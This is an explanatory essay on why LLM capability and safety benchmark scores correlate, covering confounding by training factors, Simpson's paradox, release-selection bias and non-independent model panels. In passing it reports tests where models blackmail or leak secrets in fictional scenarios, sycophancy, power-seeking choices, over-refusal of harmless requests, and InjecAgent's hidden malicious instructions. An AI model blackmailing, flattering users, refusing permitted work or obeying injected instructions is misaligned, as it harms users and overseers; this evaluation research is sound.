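# Confounding between AI capability and safety scores, and what randomised deployment can identify

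## The two scores and the causal questions asked of them

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, test each new model before releasing it. A capability score summarises how well a model does on tests of knowledge, reasoning or task completion, such as answering exam questions, solving mathematics problems or writing working code. A safety score summarises how rarely the model behaves harmfully on a test, for example when someone asks for help with a crime or tries to talk it out of its rules. A higher safety score means a safer model. The two scores often rise together from one model to the next, but this alone does not show that one causes the other.

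Suppose a team has to choose between two variants of its chatbot, A and B, where a variant is a specific model version with its settings. B scores higher than A on both the capability and safety tests. An engineer concludes that B is safer because it is more capable, so the next, more capable model should be safer still. A product manager concludes that moving users from A to B will reduce the harm they encounter. An analyst concludes that capability itself protects users, regardless of what else changed between A and B.

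The scores alone support only the claim that B did better than A on those tests under those test conditions. Each colleague has answered a different causal question, and good evidence on one question can be nearly useless for another.

### Where the scores come from

A benchmark is usually a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns against treating the score as the capability itself. A model that was trained on the test questions can score well from memory. Answer keys contain mistakes. Even rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a score sharply.

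Answers that are a letter or a number are easy to mark, but replies in open conversation need a judge. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways of judging them. On Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer, and the votes are used to rank models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. On MT-Bench, a language model grades the replies to 80 multi-turn questions. Researchers have used both as measures of "alignment", meaning roughly how well a model does what people want of it. But people tend to like clever answers as well as harmless ones, so the grader's preferences can make a safety score partly a measure of capability, whether or not capability affects safety.

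Ren and colleagues combined results from 12 capability benchmarks into one score per model. They rescaled each benchmark's results across models to mean 0 and variance 1, then computed the first principal component, which is the direction along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its position along that direction. For chat models, this direction captured 70.8% of the variance, and the scores they list run from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct. These scores are meaningful only within the model panel, the set of models being compared, and they change if the panel changes. Where necessary, Ren and colleagues also flipped safety measures, replacing the share of attacks that succeed with the share that fail.

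Both scores describe the same model, which came from a single training process. In pretraining, a neural network becomes the base model by learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Its predictions improve along a smooth power-law curve as network size, text and computation increase in the right proportions. Post-training then uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to follow instructions, keep a certain tone and decline certain requests.

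Pretraining and post-training can each affect both capability and safety scores. Post-training on mathematics problems raises capability scores, and Ren and colleagues found that some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, which is supposed to measure alignment. A training factor is anything developers set when making a model that can affect its scores, including compute, data, base model, post-training and developer effort. The capability score may closely track one of these factors. Kearns argues that the usual ways of extracting capability from benchmark results, including principal components, often recover little more than a proxy for model size.

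### Three questions, two kinds of unit

The engineer's claim raises the question of whether increasing a model's capability would change its safety score, which we can call the training question. The units are models, the imagined intervention happens during training, and the outcome is a test result.

The product manager's rollout question is whether giving users variant B instead of A would change the harm among them. Here the units are users, and the intervention is swapping one finished model for another, with no retraining. Harm is any bad result the team can define and count among users, such as dangerous advice that somebody followed.

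In the capability-alone question, the analyst asks whether harm among users would change if only capability differed. The units are again users, but the intervention requires two models that differ only in capability, with the same refusals, tone and speed. Teams do not normally have such a pair, and it isn't obvious that anyone could build one.

The choice of unit matters statistically as well as conceptually. A popular chatbot has millions of users, whereas Ren and colleagues worked with 26 chat models. A million conversations with A and B provide plenty of evidence about users but still involve only two models.

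### Potential outcomes

Statisticians have a standard notation for questions like these. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out a simple version and credits it to Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*. Take a user u. Write Y_B(u) for the harm that u would meet with variant B, and Y_A(u) for the harm that u would meet with variant A. The causal effect of B relative to A on this user is

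Y_B(u) − Y_A(u).

An effect is always relative to some alternative, so "the effect of B" is incomplete until someone names A. And nobody can ever observe this difference, because u uses either A or B during the period in question. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The statistical way around it is to give up on the individual and ask for the mean over all users:

T = E(Y_B − Y_A) = E(Y_B) − E(Y_A).

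This is the average treatment effect (Holland's term is "average causal effect"). The right-hand side is useful because users of B can supply information about E(Y_B) and users of A about E(Y_A). That information may be biased, depending on how users came to have one variant or the other. If the most adventurous users sought out B, a plain comparison mixes the effects of their habits with the effects of B. The standard remedy is random assignment, in which chance alone decides who gets which variant. In 1974, Rubin recommended it wherever possible, but he also defended the use of carefully controlled non-random data as reasonable and often necessary.

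An average effect can hide differences between individual units. Holland recounts a 1935 dispute between the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher over what "no effect" should mean. Neyman cared whether the average effect was zero, and Fisher whether the effect was zero for every unit. Neyman's position is fairly easy to accept for a fertiliser trial but harder to accept for safety, because B could spare many users a small harm and expose a few to a grave one, and T could still be zero.

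The notation fits the rollout question well but the training question badly, because on Holland's account a cause must be something that could, at least in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. One example of a mistake in Holland's paper is the hypothesis that scholastic achievement affects a pupil's choice of secondary school. Achievement is an attribute of the pupil, so an experimenter cannot assign it. "Capability makes models safer" has the same form, since it claims that one trait of a model causes another.

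In the engineer's defence, I think this objection is only half right about models, because a model is much easier to shape than a pupil.

A developer can post-train one base model in two ways and compare the results. But the treatment is then the training procedure, and the capability score is one of its outcomes. Many different procedures can raise that score by the same amount.

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines use cholesterol to show what goes wrong. In their example, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease, HDL cholesterol prevents it, and researchers measure only the total. With their invented numbers, a medium total carries a 0.8 probability of heart disease when LDL is the high component and 0.1 when HDL is. Setting the total to medium therefore has no single effect. Worse, a randomised trial would measure one of the possible effects with no sign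 that reaching the same total another way would have produced a different one.

A capability score is a total of this sort, a weighted sum of benchmark results. More pretraining text might raise it, and so might intensive practice on mathematics. These two changes might affect the safety score differently, or they might affect it in the same way. In a second example from Spirtes and Scheines, both ways of reaching a medium total give a probability of 0.3, so the question has one answer.

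Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, raise the same difficulty for language models. A developer who wants a more honest model could use human feedback, or constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the training. People have no shared intuition about whether these are two ways of doing the same thing or two different things. Jørgensen and colleagues ask researchers to specify how the model's other attributes may or may not change.

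*Compared to What?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in prompts, where changing a patient's gender also means changing the words around it, and takes three remedies from the causal inference literature. Researchers can narrow the intervention until the remaining variation doesn't matter, carry it out in several ways and check that the effect is stable, or find conditions under which an average over the versions is still meaningful. For the engineer, narrowing looks the most practical. An experiment could answer the narrower question, "Would doubling the pretraining compute, with the same post-training recipe, change the safety score?"

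### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Causal graphs are a second notation for the same ideas. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, draws an arrow from one variable to another when the first directly affects the second, and treats each variable as a function of the variables with arrows into it plus a random disturbance. The strong assumptions are in the missing arrows, since leaving one out means assuming there is no direct effect. Intervening on a variable means replacing the equation that normally determines it with a chosen value. Solving the remaining equations gives Rubin's potential outcomes, so the choice of notation is mostly a matter of convenience.

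A confounder is a common cause of two quantities that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other:

capability score ← pretraining compute → safety score

The idea goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time* (1956). Hofer-Szabó's *The Common Cause Principle* quotes this line from it: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause." For example, if both lamps in a room go out at once, we suspect the fuse.

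The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) states that when two events correlate, either one causes the other or an earlier common cause accounts for both. In the latter case, the correlation disappears once we hold the common cause fixed. For example, low pressure causes both falling barometer readings and storms, so a faulty barometer doesn't affect the weather. Similarly, raising a capability score without changing compute might not improve safety.

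In the simple linear case, if hidden common causes are possible, the engineer can infer nothing about the causal effect from the correlation alone. Spirtes and Scheines point out that for any correlation and any effect size, some causal model produces both.

Reichenbach's principle also assumes that the data come from a stable probability distribution. The encyclopedia entry gives the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London, which have both risen for centuries and so correlate across years without any plausible common cause. Successive model releases also form a time series, and two scores that both rise year after year will correlate for that reason alone.

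A mediator is a quantity through which a cause produces its effect:

variant → refusals of dangerous requests → harm among users

If B reduces harm by refusing more often, those refusals are part of B's effect. Comparing only users who received the same number of refusals removes that part, so adjusting for refusals as if they were a confounder is a mistake here. The same variable can also play different roles in different questions. Capability is a mediator when we ask how compute affects safety through capability, but it is the supposed cause in the engineer's claim.

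A collider is a common effect of two quantities:

capability score → decision to release ← safety score

A collider causes bias only when someone selects on it. If companies release a model only when it is strong on at least one score, models weak on both never reach the public, and a panel of released models can show a trade-off that is absent among all the models trained. Greenland and Pearl (2017), in *Causal Diagrams*, give an extreme case in which two independent variables, each 0 or 1, become exact opposites once we look only at cases where they sum to one.

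Greenland and Pearl also distinguish two meanings of "control". An experimenter controls a variable by setting its value, while someone with observational data controls for a variable by comparing cases that happen to share its value. Comparing users of equally capable models is control in the observational sense, and those models may differ in other ways. Answering the capability-alone question requires control in the experimental sense.

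### What randomising users can change

Holland distinguishes variables whose values exist before a unit receives the treatment from those whose values arise afterwards, and only the latter can measure an effect. The team measures B's safety score on the model before deployment, whereas harm among users is an outcome of deployment. Pearl's corresponding rule for graphs is that intervening on a variable can affect only the variables downstream of it. A user's assignment is upstream of what that user experiences but not of the test result, so randomising users can change harm among them but not either variant's safety score.

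Assigning users to the B group does change the safety score of the model they have, but it also changes that model's capability score, tone and speed. Across users, all four vary only with the assignment. A company might also train its next model on the conversations from the experiment, and that model could well score differently, but it would be a new variant that would be tested separately before anyone used it.

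## How shared training factors make capability and safety scores move together

Training determines a variant's capability and safety scores before anyone uses it. An explanation of why the scores correlate across models therefore has to start with developers' training choices that affect both.

### The graph from training to scores

A simple version of the process looks like this:

developer resources and release date → compute, data and post-training

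compute and data → base model

base model and post-training → capability score

base model and post-training → safety score

There is no arrow between the two scores. They can still correlate, because every training factor is upstream of both. How strongly, and in which direction, depends on the signs of the effects. For a typical safety test, one that checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, reasonable expectations are:

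| Training factor | Effect on capability score | Effect on safety score |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining compute | + | + but weaker |
| Better data | + | unclear |
| Filtering out dangerous material | − in the filtered subjects | + |
| Base model | depends on the model | depends on the model |
| Post-training for skills | + | either sign |
| Safety post-training | zero or slightly − | + |
| Later release date | + | + |
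| More developer resources | + | + |

Some of these signs have much better support than others. The effect of compute on capability is among the best-supported findings in the field. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a regression to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It predicts a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from its training compute, release period and developer. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a rise of 0.79 in the log-odds of a correct answer, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69% correct.

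Evidence on whether larger models are safer is mixed. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Among the 46 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, larger ones violated medical ethics less often (a rank correlation of −0.36 between size and violations). But *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no general correlation between a model's size and how often attacks on it succeed. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) compared five models and found that the largest was the safest and the smallest the least safe, but cautioned against attributing this to size because the models also differed in training data and post-training, as models do in nearly all such comparisons.

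Training data can move capability and safety scores in the same direction or in opposite directions. Cleaner text should make a model more capable, but it can still include well-written material about explosives. Removing dangerous biology from the pretraining data should lead to fewer harmful answers about biology and somewhat lower scores on biology exams.

The compute and data used to train a base model affect every model built on it. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) treat the base model as a common cause of all of a model's capabilities, and fine-tuning as an intervention on those capabilities. They used data from a public leaderboard covering 4,576 models and six benchmarks. For each of the eight most popular base models, they found the three main directions along which its descendants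 differed. These directions were roughly the same for five of the base models but not for the other three, so what a capability score measures depends partly on which base models' descendants are in the panel. Their causal graph covers only capabilities, but the base model influences safety scores in the same way.

Post-training can then make two models built from the same base model differ widely in safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* reports sharp safety differences between versions of two Qwen models that reason at length before answering and versions that don't, even though they share the same base models. Training for particular skills doesn't reliably make models safer or less safe. When Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts, the violation rate fell in seven pairs, and the average change was indistinguishable from zero. Google's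 MedGemma had a higher violation rate than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and a lower one at 27 billion.

Release date is in the table as a proxy for whatever changed over time, including better methods, bigger budgets and more attention to safety. Mertens and colleagues estimate that matching a given MMLU-Pro score took 7.5 times less compute at the end of the period they studied than at the start. Newer models also tended to commit fewer violations in the hospital test, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violations.

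Richer developers can buy more compute, better data and more safety work. In the hospital test, the median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones, which probably reflects resources, among other things. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old proprietary model, was an exception at 93.3%. Developers also choose what to spend on. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar scores for knowledge, but avoided these actions in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions respectively.

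It is less clear that the developer matters once the other factors are known. Among open-weight models, Nakao and Takemoto found almost no variation between model families after accounting for size and release date. But they compared only four families, and they note that Llama models still had high violation rates even at 70 billion parameters.

### A worked example

Let T be a training factor such as compute, and let C and S be the capability and safety scores, all standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that

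C = 0.8T + noise

S = 0.6T + noise

where the two noise terms are independent of T and of each other. The correlation between C and S is the product of the two effects, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Among models with the same T, only the noise varies, and the correlation is zero.

A model one standard deviation more capable than another is, on average, 0.48 standard deviations safer. An engineer could use this correlation to predict the safety score of the next model from the same process, but not to predict the effect of raising capability without changing T. That change would leave the safety score where it was.

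Now add safety post-training, P, which varies independently of T. Suppose it costs a little capability and buys a lot of safety:

C = 0.8T − 0.3P + noise

S = 0.6T + 0.7P + noise

with less noise than before, so that both variances stay at 1. T still contributes 0.48 to the correlation, and P contributes −0.3 × 0.7 = −0.21, which leaves 0.27.

The correlation of 0.27 holds only for a panel in which compute and safety post-training both vary freely. It would be −0.44 if every model had the same compute, and 0.70 if every model had the same safety post-training. Three researchers could therefore study models from the same process, report these three different correlations, and all be right about their own panels, even though neither score affects the other in any of them.

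T and P are also unlikely to be independent, since a developer that can afford a huge training run can usually afford a safety team. If T and P correlate at 0.5 and the equations are otherwise unchanged, the correlation between the scores rises back to 0.44.

The same arithmetic makes weak correlations hard to interpret. *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of how prone models are to unsafe actions when they work as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models. It concludes that making models more capable does not inherently make them safer. A correlation near zero is poor evidence for this conclusion, though it may well be true, because a strong positive path and a strong negative path that nearly cancel would produce the same number.

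### Reversal within developers

A correlation across all models can even have the opposite sign from the correlation inside every group of them. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Here are invented scores for nine models from three developers:

| Developer | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (few resources) | capability 30, safety 50 | capability 40, safety 45 | capability 50, safety 40 |
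| Y (more resources) | capability 50, safety 70 | capability 60, safety 65 | capability 70, safety 60 |
| Z (most resources) | capability 70, safety 90 | capability 80, safety 85 | capability 90, safety 80 |

Across all nine models, the correlation between capability and safety scores is 0.76. Among each developer's models it is −1, because every step up in capability comes with a five-point drop in safety. The pooled correlation is positive only because Z's models score higher than Y's on both measures, and Y's score higher than X's.

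If resources raise both scores, the comparison within developers is closer to what the engineer wants, because it holds resources fixed. But it still doesn't isolate the effect of capability. Perhaps each developer did its safety post-training on the small model and rushed the large one out, in which case the large model scored ten points lower because of the rush, not its capability. To find out, the engineer would need to know how the developers made the models, which more rows of the same data wouldn't show.

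The relationship is less consistent in real panels. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI did better in the blackmail scenarios, while more capable models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Qwen did worse. The overall correlation was weak and negative. However, the study included only four to eight models from each developer.

The hospital test showed a related pattern, though it involved two kinds of refusal rather than capability. Across all 72 models, Nakao and Takemoto found almost no relation between violations and over-refusal, or turning down harmless instructions (a rank correlation of −0.10). But the correlation was −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models, so within those families, versions that broke the rules less also tended to refuse more harmless requests. Anyone who looked only at the pooled data would have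 concluded that models could become safer without refusing more of these requests.

### Selection for release

So far, the panel has contained every model that developers trained. In practice, outsiders see only the models companies release, and the decision to release is a collider.

Suppose a company trains many candidate models whose capability and safety scores are independent and standard normal. It adds the two scores and releases the half with the highest totals. Among the released models, the scores correlate at about −0.47. The release rule creates this false trade-off by removing the models that are weak on both scores. If the company releases only the top 16 per cent, the correlation is about −0.67.

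The calculation is short. Take the sum and the difference of the two scores, each rescaled to variance 1. For independent normal scores, these are independent too. Selecting on the sum squeezes its variance and leaves the variance of the difference alone. In the top half, the variance of the sum falls to 0.36, and the correlation between the original scores becomes

(0.36 − 1) / (0.36 + 1) = −0.47.

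The top 16 per cent are the candidates whose sum is more than one standard deviation above average. Among them, the standardised sum has a variance of 0.20, which gives a correlation of −0.67.

Selection can also hide a real correlation. In the worked example, the candidates' scores correlate at 0.48 because of shared compute. If the company releases only the better half, the correlation among released models is about 0.02. An outsider who sees only those models might wrongly conclude that the two scores have no common cause.

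A company creates a false trade-off between independent scores when it lets strength on one make up for weakness on the other. Setting a separate minimum for each score creates no correlation between them.

Outsiders rarely know what rule a company used to choose a model for release, or how many candidates it discarded. Kearns lists survivorship bias as one reason to doubt that language models form a statistical "population", because commercial developers might release only the models that did well in internal tests.

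### Overlap between the tests, and real effects of capability

Even without confounding by training factors, capability and safety scores may be correlated because the safety test requires skill or knowledge to pass, or because capability itself changes how a model behaves.

Ren and colleagues treat a high correlation as a sign that a safety benchmark is probably measuring capability. They note that SAT and ACT mathematics scores, which are meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at about 0.82, and that capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.68 on average. They count correlations below 0.40 as low.

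A high correlation between capability and safety scores is a reason to suspect that the tests overlap, but it doesn't prove that they do. If compute had effects of 0.95 on capability and 0.9 on safety, the scores would correlate at 0.86 even if the tests had no content in common. Finding overlap requires examining how the tests work.

Wang and colleagues compared capability scores with scores on several tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads a record of an agent's actions and judges whether they were unsafe, which takes knowledge. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a knowledge test. The share of safe records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. Both figures come from the same answers, so whether R-Judge looked like a capability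 test depended only on how the answers were scored.

Overlap can also lower the safety scores of capable models. AgentHarm, another of these tests, gives an agent a harmful task with several steps and measures how much of it the agent completes. An agent that attempts the task and fails therefore counts as safe, just like one that refuses.

InjecAgent, which hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, has a similar problem with unusable replies. Llama-3.1-8B gave valid replies to only 116 of 300 items. Its safety score is 12% if invalid replies count as successful attacks and 74% if they count as safe. More capable models tended to give more valid replies, so this choice changes the scores of weak models far more than those of strong ones.

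In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran 26 small language models, none larger than 4 billion parameters, through widely used safety tests. In most of these tests, a language model judge scored each reply 0 if it was harmful, 1 if it was safe and 0.5 if it was neither. Gibberish usually scores 0.5, so it is rated safer than competent harmful advice and less safe than a clear refusal.

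On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, 55% of the replies from a subset of 16 models got the middle mark, meaning they were ambiguous. A model's rank shifted by 7.4 places on average depending on how Shaik and colleagues counted those replies. On a test of short, blunt requests, only 6% of replies were ambiguous and the ranks hardly moved.

By contrast, a real effect of capability would show up among users as well as on the test. A more capable model may recognise a harmful request disguised as a chemistry lesson, but it may also give much better instructions when it complies with one. Ren and colleagues similarly say that more capable systems should cause fewer accidents but could do more damage when used maliciously. So capability may well affect behaviour, and whether it makes a model safer or more dangerous may depend on the type of harm.

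The engineer therefore needs to separate three cases that can produce identical scores. If the correlation comes from shared compute, raising capability by another route does not improve safety. If it comes from overlap between what the capability and safety tests measure, raising capability improves the safety score but may leave harm among users unchanged. Raising capability makes the model safer only if capability itself changes the model's behaviour.

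### Models are not independent observations

Shared training factors make a correlation between capability and safety scores hard to interpret, even in a very large panel of models. Panels also contain fewer independent models than their size suggests, because many of the models are related.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examines 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. Only six were trained from scratch. The rest were fine-tuned from those six, either directly or through other fine-tuned models, so the 21 models form six family trees. *PhyloLM* (2024) uses methods from population genetics to reconstruct such trees from the text that models produce, and it correctly recovers known families.

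Relatives share a base model, and with it much of whatever pushed their scores up or down. Suppose the panel has n models in families of m, and the two scores are in fact unrelated. For estimating the correlation between the scores, the panel is then worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r_C × r_S)

independent models, where r_C and r_S are the correlations between relatives on each score. With 21 models in six families, m averages 3.5. If relatives correlate at 0.9 on both scores, the panel is worth about seven models. Among 21 independent models, two unrelated scores will show a correlation stronger than 0.43 in either direction one time in twenty. Among seven, the figure is 0.75.

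Besides a shared base model, a shared developer or architecture can also link models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random guessing. A shared developer and a shared architecture each raised the rate by about seven percentage points.

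More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. On another leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models from competing companies also make similar forecasting errors. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Counting each developer as one observation is therefore better than counting each model, but it probably still overstates the number of independent observations.

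Asking each model more questions does not help either. As *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out, repeating a prompt only draws again from the same model's distribution. This makes the estimate of that model's score more precise but adds no new models to the panel.

Wang and colleagues ran into the problem when comparing two safety tests. With seven models, scores on the two tests seemed negatively related, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 18 models came from only eight developers, so leaving out a single developer could move the correlation to anywhere between −0.22 and 0.39.

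## Measuring the correlation across released models

An engineer can measure the correlation between capability and safety scores using benchmark results for a few dozen public models. The calculation is short, but the result depends heavily on the choice of models and tests.

### The calculation, step by step

The engineer starts by choosing the models and tests, ideally using a rule set before seeing any scores, because adding or dropping a few models can change the result. Zhu (2026) took this approach in *One Capability or Many?*, using a public leaderboard of 548 model configurations, where one model can appear several times with different reasoning settings. Zhu kept tests with results for at least 60 configurations, and configurations with results on at least eight of those tests. Of the 421 configurations that passed, only 96 had results on all twelve tests in the final set.

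The next step is to make every safety score point the same way, which sometimes requires a judgement about what counts as safe. WMDP, for example, tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and Ren and colleagues treated a lower score on it as safer.

The capability score is again a model's position along the first principal component. The engineer puts the rescaled capability results in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each of b tests. Multiplying B by a list of weights w, one per test, gives Bw, which has one number for each model. The first principal component is the list of weights that maximises the variance of Bw, with the squares of the weights summing to 1. Its sign is arbitrary, so the engineer flips it if good results get negative scores.

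Researchers usually report the share of variance that this component captures. If every pair of tests correlates at r, the weights are all equal and the share is

(1 + (b − 1) × r) / b.

Ren and colleagues used twelve tests with an average correlation of 0.68. For these, the formula gives 71%, almost exactly the share they reported. So the share mostly restates how strongly the tests correlate with one another. It doesn't show that there is one underlying ability, or what that ability would be.

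The share of variance captured by the first component also varies with the choice of tests. It was 79.4% across Zhu's 96 configurations. In *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from tests of AI agents, the figure is 54.8% when similar benchmarks are grouped together and 25% to 33.5% when they are kept apart. Two models with the same capability score can also have quite different skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis in which the second component amounted to "Claudiness", meaning strong coding but poor vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

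Principal components also force the capability score to absorb errors specific to individual tests, as Kearns points out. Factor analysis, a related method, gives each test its own error term and so can keep some of that noise out of the score.

With both scores in hand, the engineer ranks the models on each and computes Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

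where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Ranks suit benchmarks because a five-point gap near the top of a test may not mean the same as a five-point gap near the bottom. But they also throw away the size of the gaps. Ren and colleagues found that scores on MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking and harmful choices in text adventure games, hardly changed from model to model. Its rank correlation with capability was still −0.50.

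The last step is an interval. The usual method, due to Ronald Fisher, transforms the correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). The engineer adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and transforms the two ends back. Take a correlation of 0.48, the value that shared compute alone produced in the earlier worked example. With 20 models, z is 0.523 and the margin is 0.475, so the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.76. An engineer with this result could not rule out a negligible relationship or a very strong one.

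| Independent models | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.48 |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.43 to 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.05 to 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.23 to 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.31 to 0.62 |
| 400 | 0.40 to 0.55 |

Intervals for rank correlations are slightly wider than these. They should be wider still when models are related, because the formula assumes independent observations. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, handled this by resampling whole model families. They drew families at random with replacement, included every model in each family drawn, and recomputed the correlation. They repeated this many times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

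Some studies use very small panels of models. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what models leave out of medical answers, used five models to test whether one of its measures rises with the intensity of safety training. The rank correlation was 0.10, with a 90% interval from −0.79 to 0.85, which is compatible with both a strong negative and a strong positive correlation.

### The 2024 results

Ren and colleagues used this kind of calculation to look for "safetywashing", by which they mean passing off gains in capability as progress on safety. They correlated each safety benchmark with their capability score and with training compute. They could find or estimate compute for 21 of their 26 chat models, calculating it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text).

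These are some of their results for chat models, with higher scores always meaning safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long passages | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | quality of conversation | 0.79 | 0.80 |
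| Chatbot Arena | users' preferences | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | discrimination in decisions such as loans | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | resisting attempts to get around refusals | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | harmful choices in games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's opinions | −0.67 | −0.67 |
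| WMDP biosecurity | lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Around half of the benchmarks examined correlated highly with capability. Those at the top of the table mostly test knowledge and comprehension. The correlations at the bottom are negative because more capable models knew more about dangerous subjects and were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

A benchmark's correlation with capability was hard to guess from its name or purpose. In BBQ, a test of social bias, only some questions can be answered from the accompanying passage. Among chat models, the correlation between scores and capability was −0.37 for the unanswerable questions and 0.77 for the answerable ones.

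Many of these correlations are imprecise. Ren and colleagues use 0.40 as their cut-off for a low correlation. With 26 independent models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.68, and the upper end is as high as the average correlation between their capability tests. The same formula gives −0.63 to 0.08 for the human-written jailbreaks, so even the sign is uncertain. These intervals also assume that the models are independent, but eight of the 26 belonged to the Qwen1.5 series. The results at the two ends of the table are strong enough to hold despite these problems, but the ordering in the middle may not be reliable.

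### From a correlation to what a benchmark measures

Ren and colleagues read a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark measures capability. To support this, they warn against the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. If a truthfulness test ranks models in nearly the same order as a set of exams, they see little reason to treat truthfulness as something separate. They take a low correlation as a sign that a test measures something distinct, but not that it measures it well.

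In some cases there is better evidence than the correlation. One is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 70% confident should be right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's stated probability and what turned out to be true. Let C be the model's confidence and A(C) its accuracy when it has that confidence. The Brier score then splits into two parts:

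E[(A(C) − C)²] + E[A(C)(1 − A(C))].

The left-hand part is the calibration error. The right-hand part shrinks towards zero as a model becomes highly accurate, however well calibrated it is. A more accurate model can therefore get a better Brier score without being better calibrated. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between calibration measured by the Brier score and accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test. When they used only the calibration error, the correlation fell to 0.20.

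GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is another easy case because it is plainly an exam. Ren and colleagues included it because researchers use it in experiments on how people might supervise models that know more than they do. Its capability correlation was 0.78.

There is no such derivation for MT-Bench or ETHICS, so the inference is weaker. But Ren and colleagues also have a more practical aim, to stop developers from advertising a safety gain that any larger model would have achieved. For that purpose, it may not matter whether a benchmark measures capability or merely improves with the same compute, because the developer could raise the score in either case by building a bigger model. The distinction does matter if the common cause is safety training, because a bigger model without that training would not score higher.

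### Are later models just better trained for safety?

The most obvious objection to the 2024 study is that later models tend to be both more capable and more heavily trained for safety, so its correlations may reflect only that both increased over the same period. If so, a researcher could raise or lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with more or less safety training.

This explanation of the high correlations in 2024 isn't very convincing. The Qwen1.5 models, a single generation from one developer, had capability scores from −7.56 to 2.46, about four-fifths of the range of the whole panel. Differences in size are a much more likely reason for that spread than release date. The pattern across benchmarks doesn't fit the explanation either. Safety training aims most directly at refusing harmful requests, so if it had driven the correlations, those for jailbreak tests should have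 been among the most positive. They were negative, while those for exam-like tests were strongly positive.

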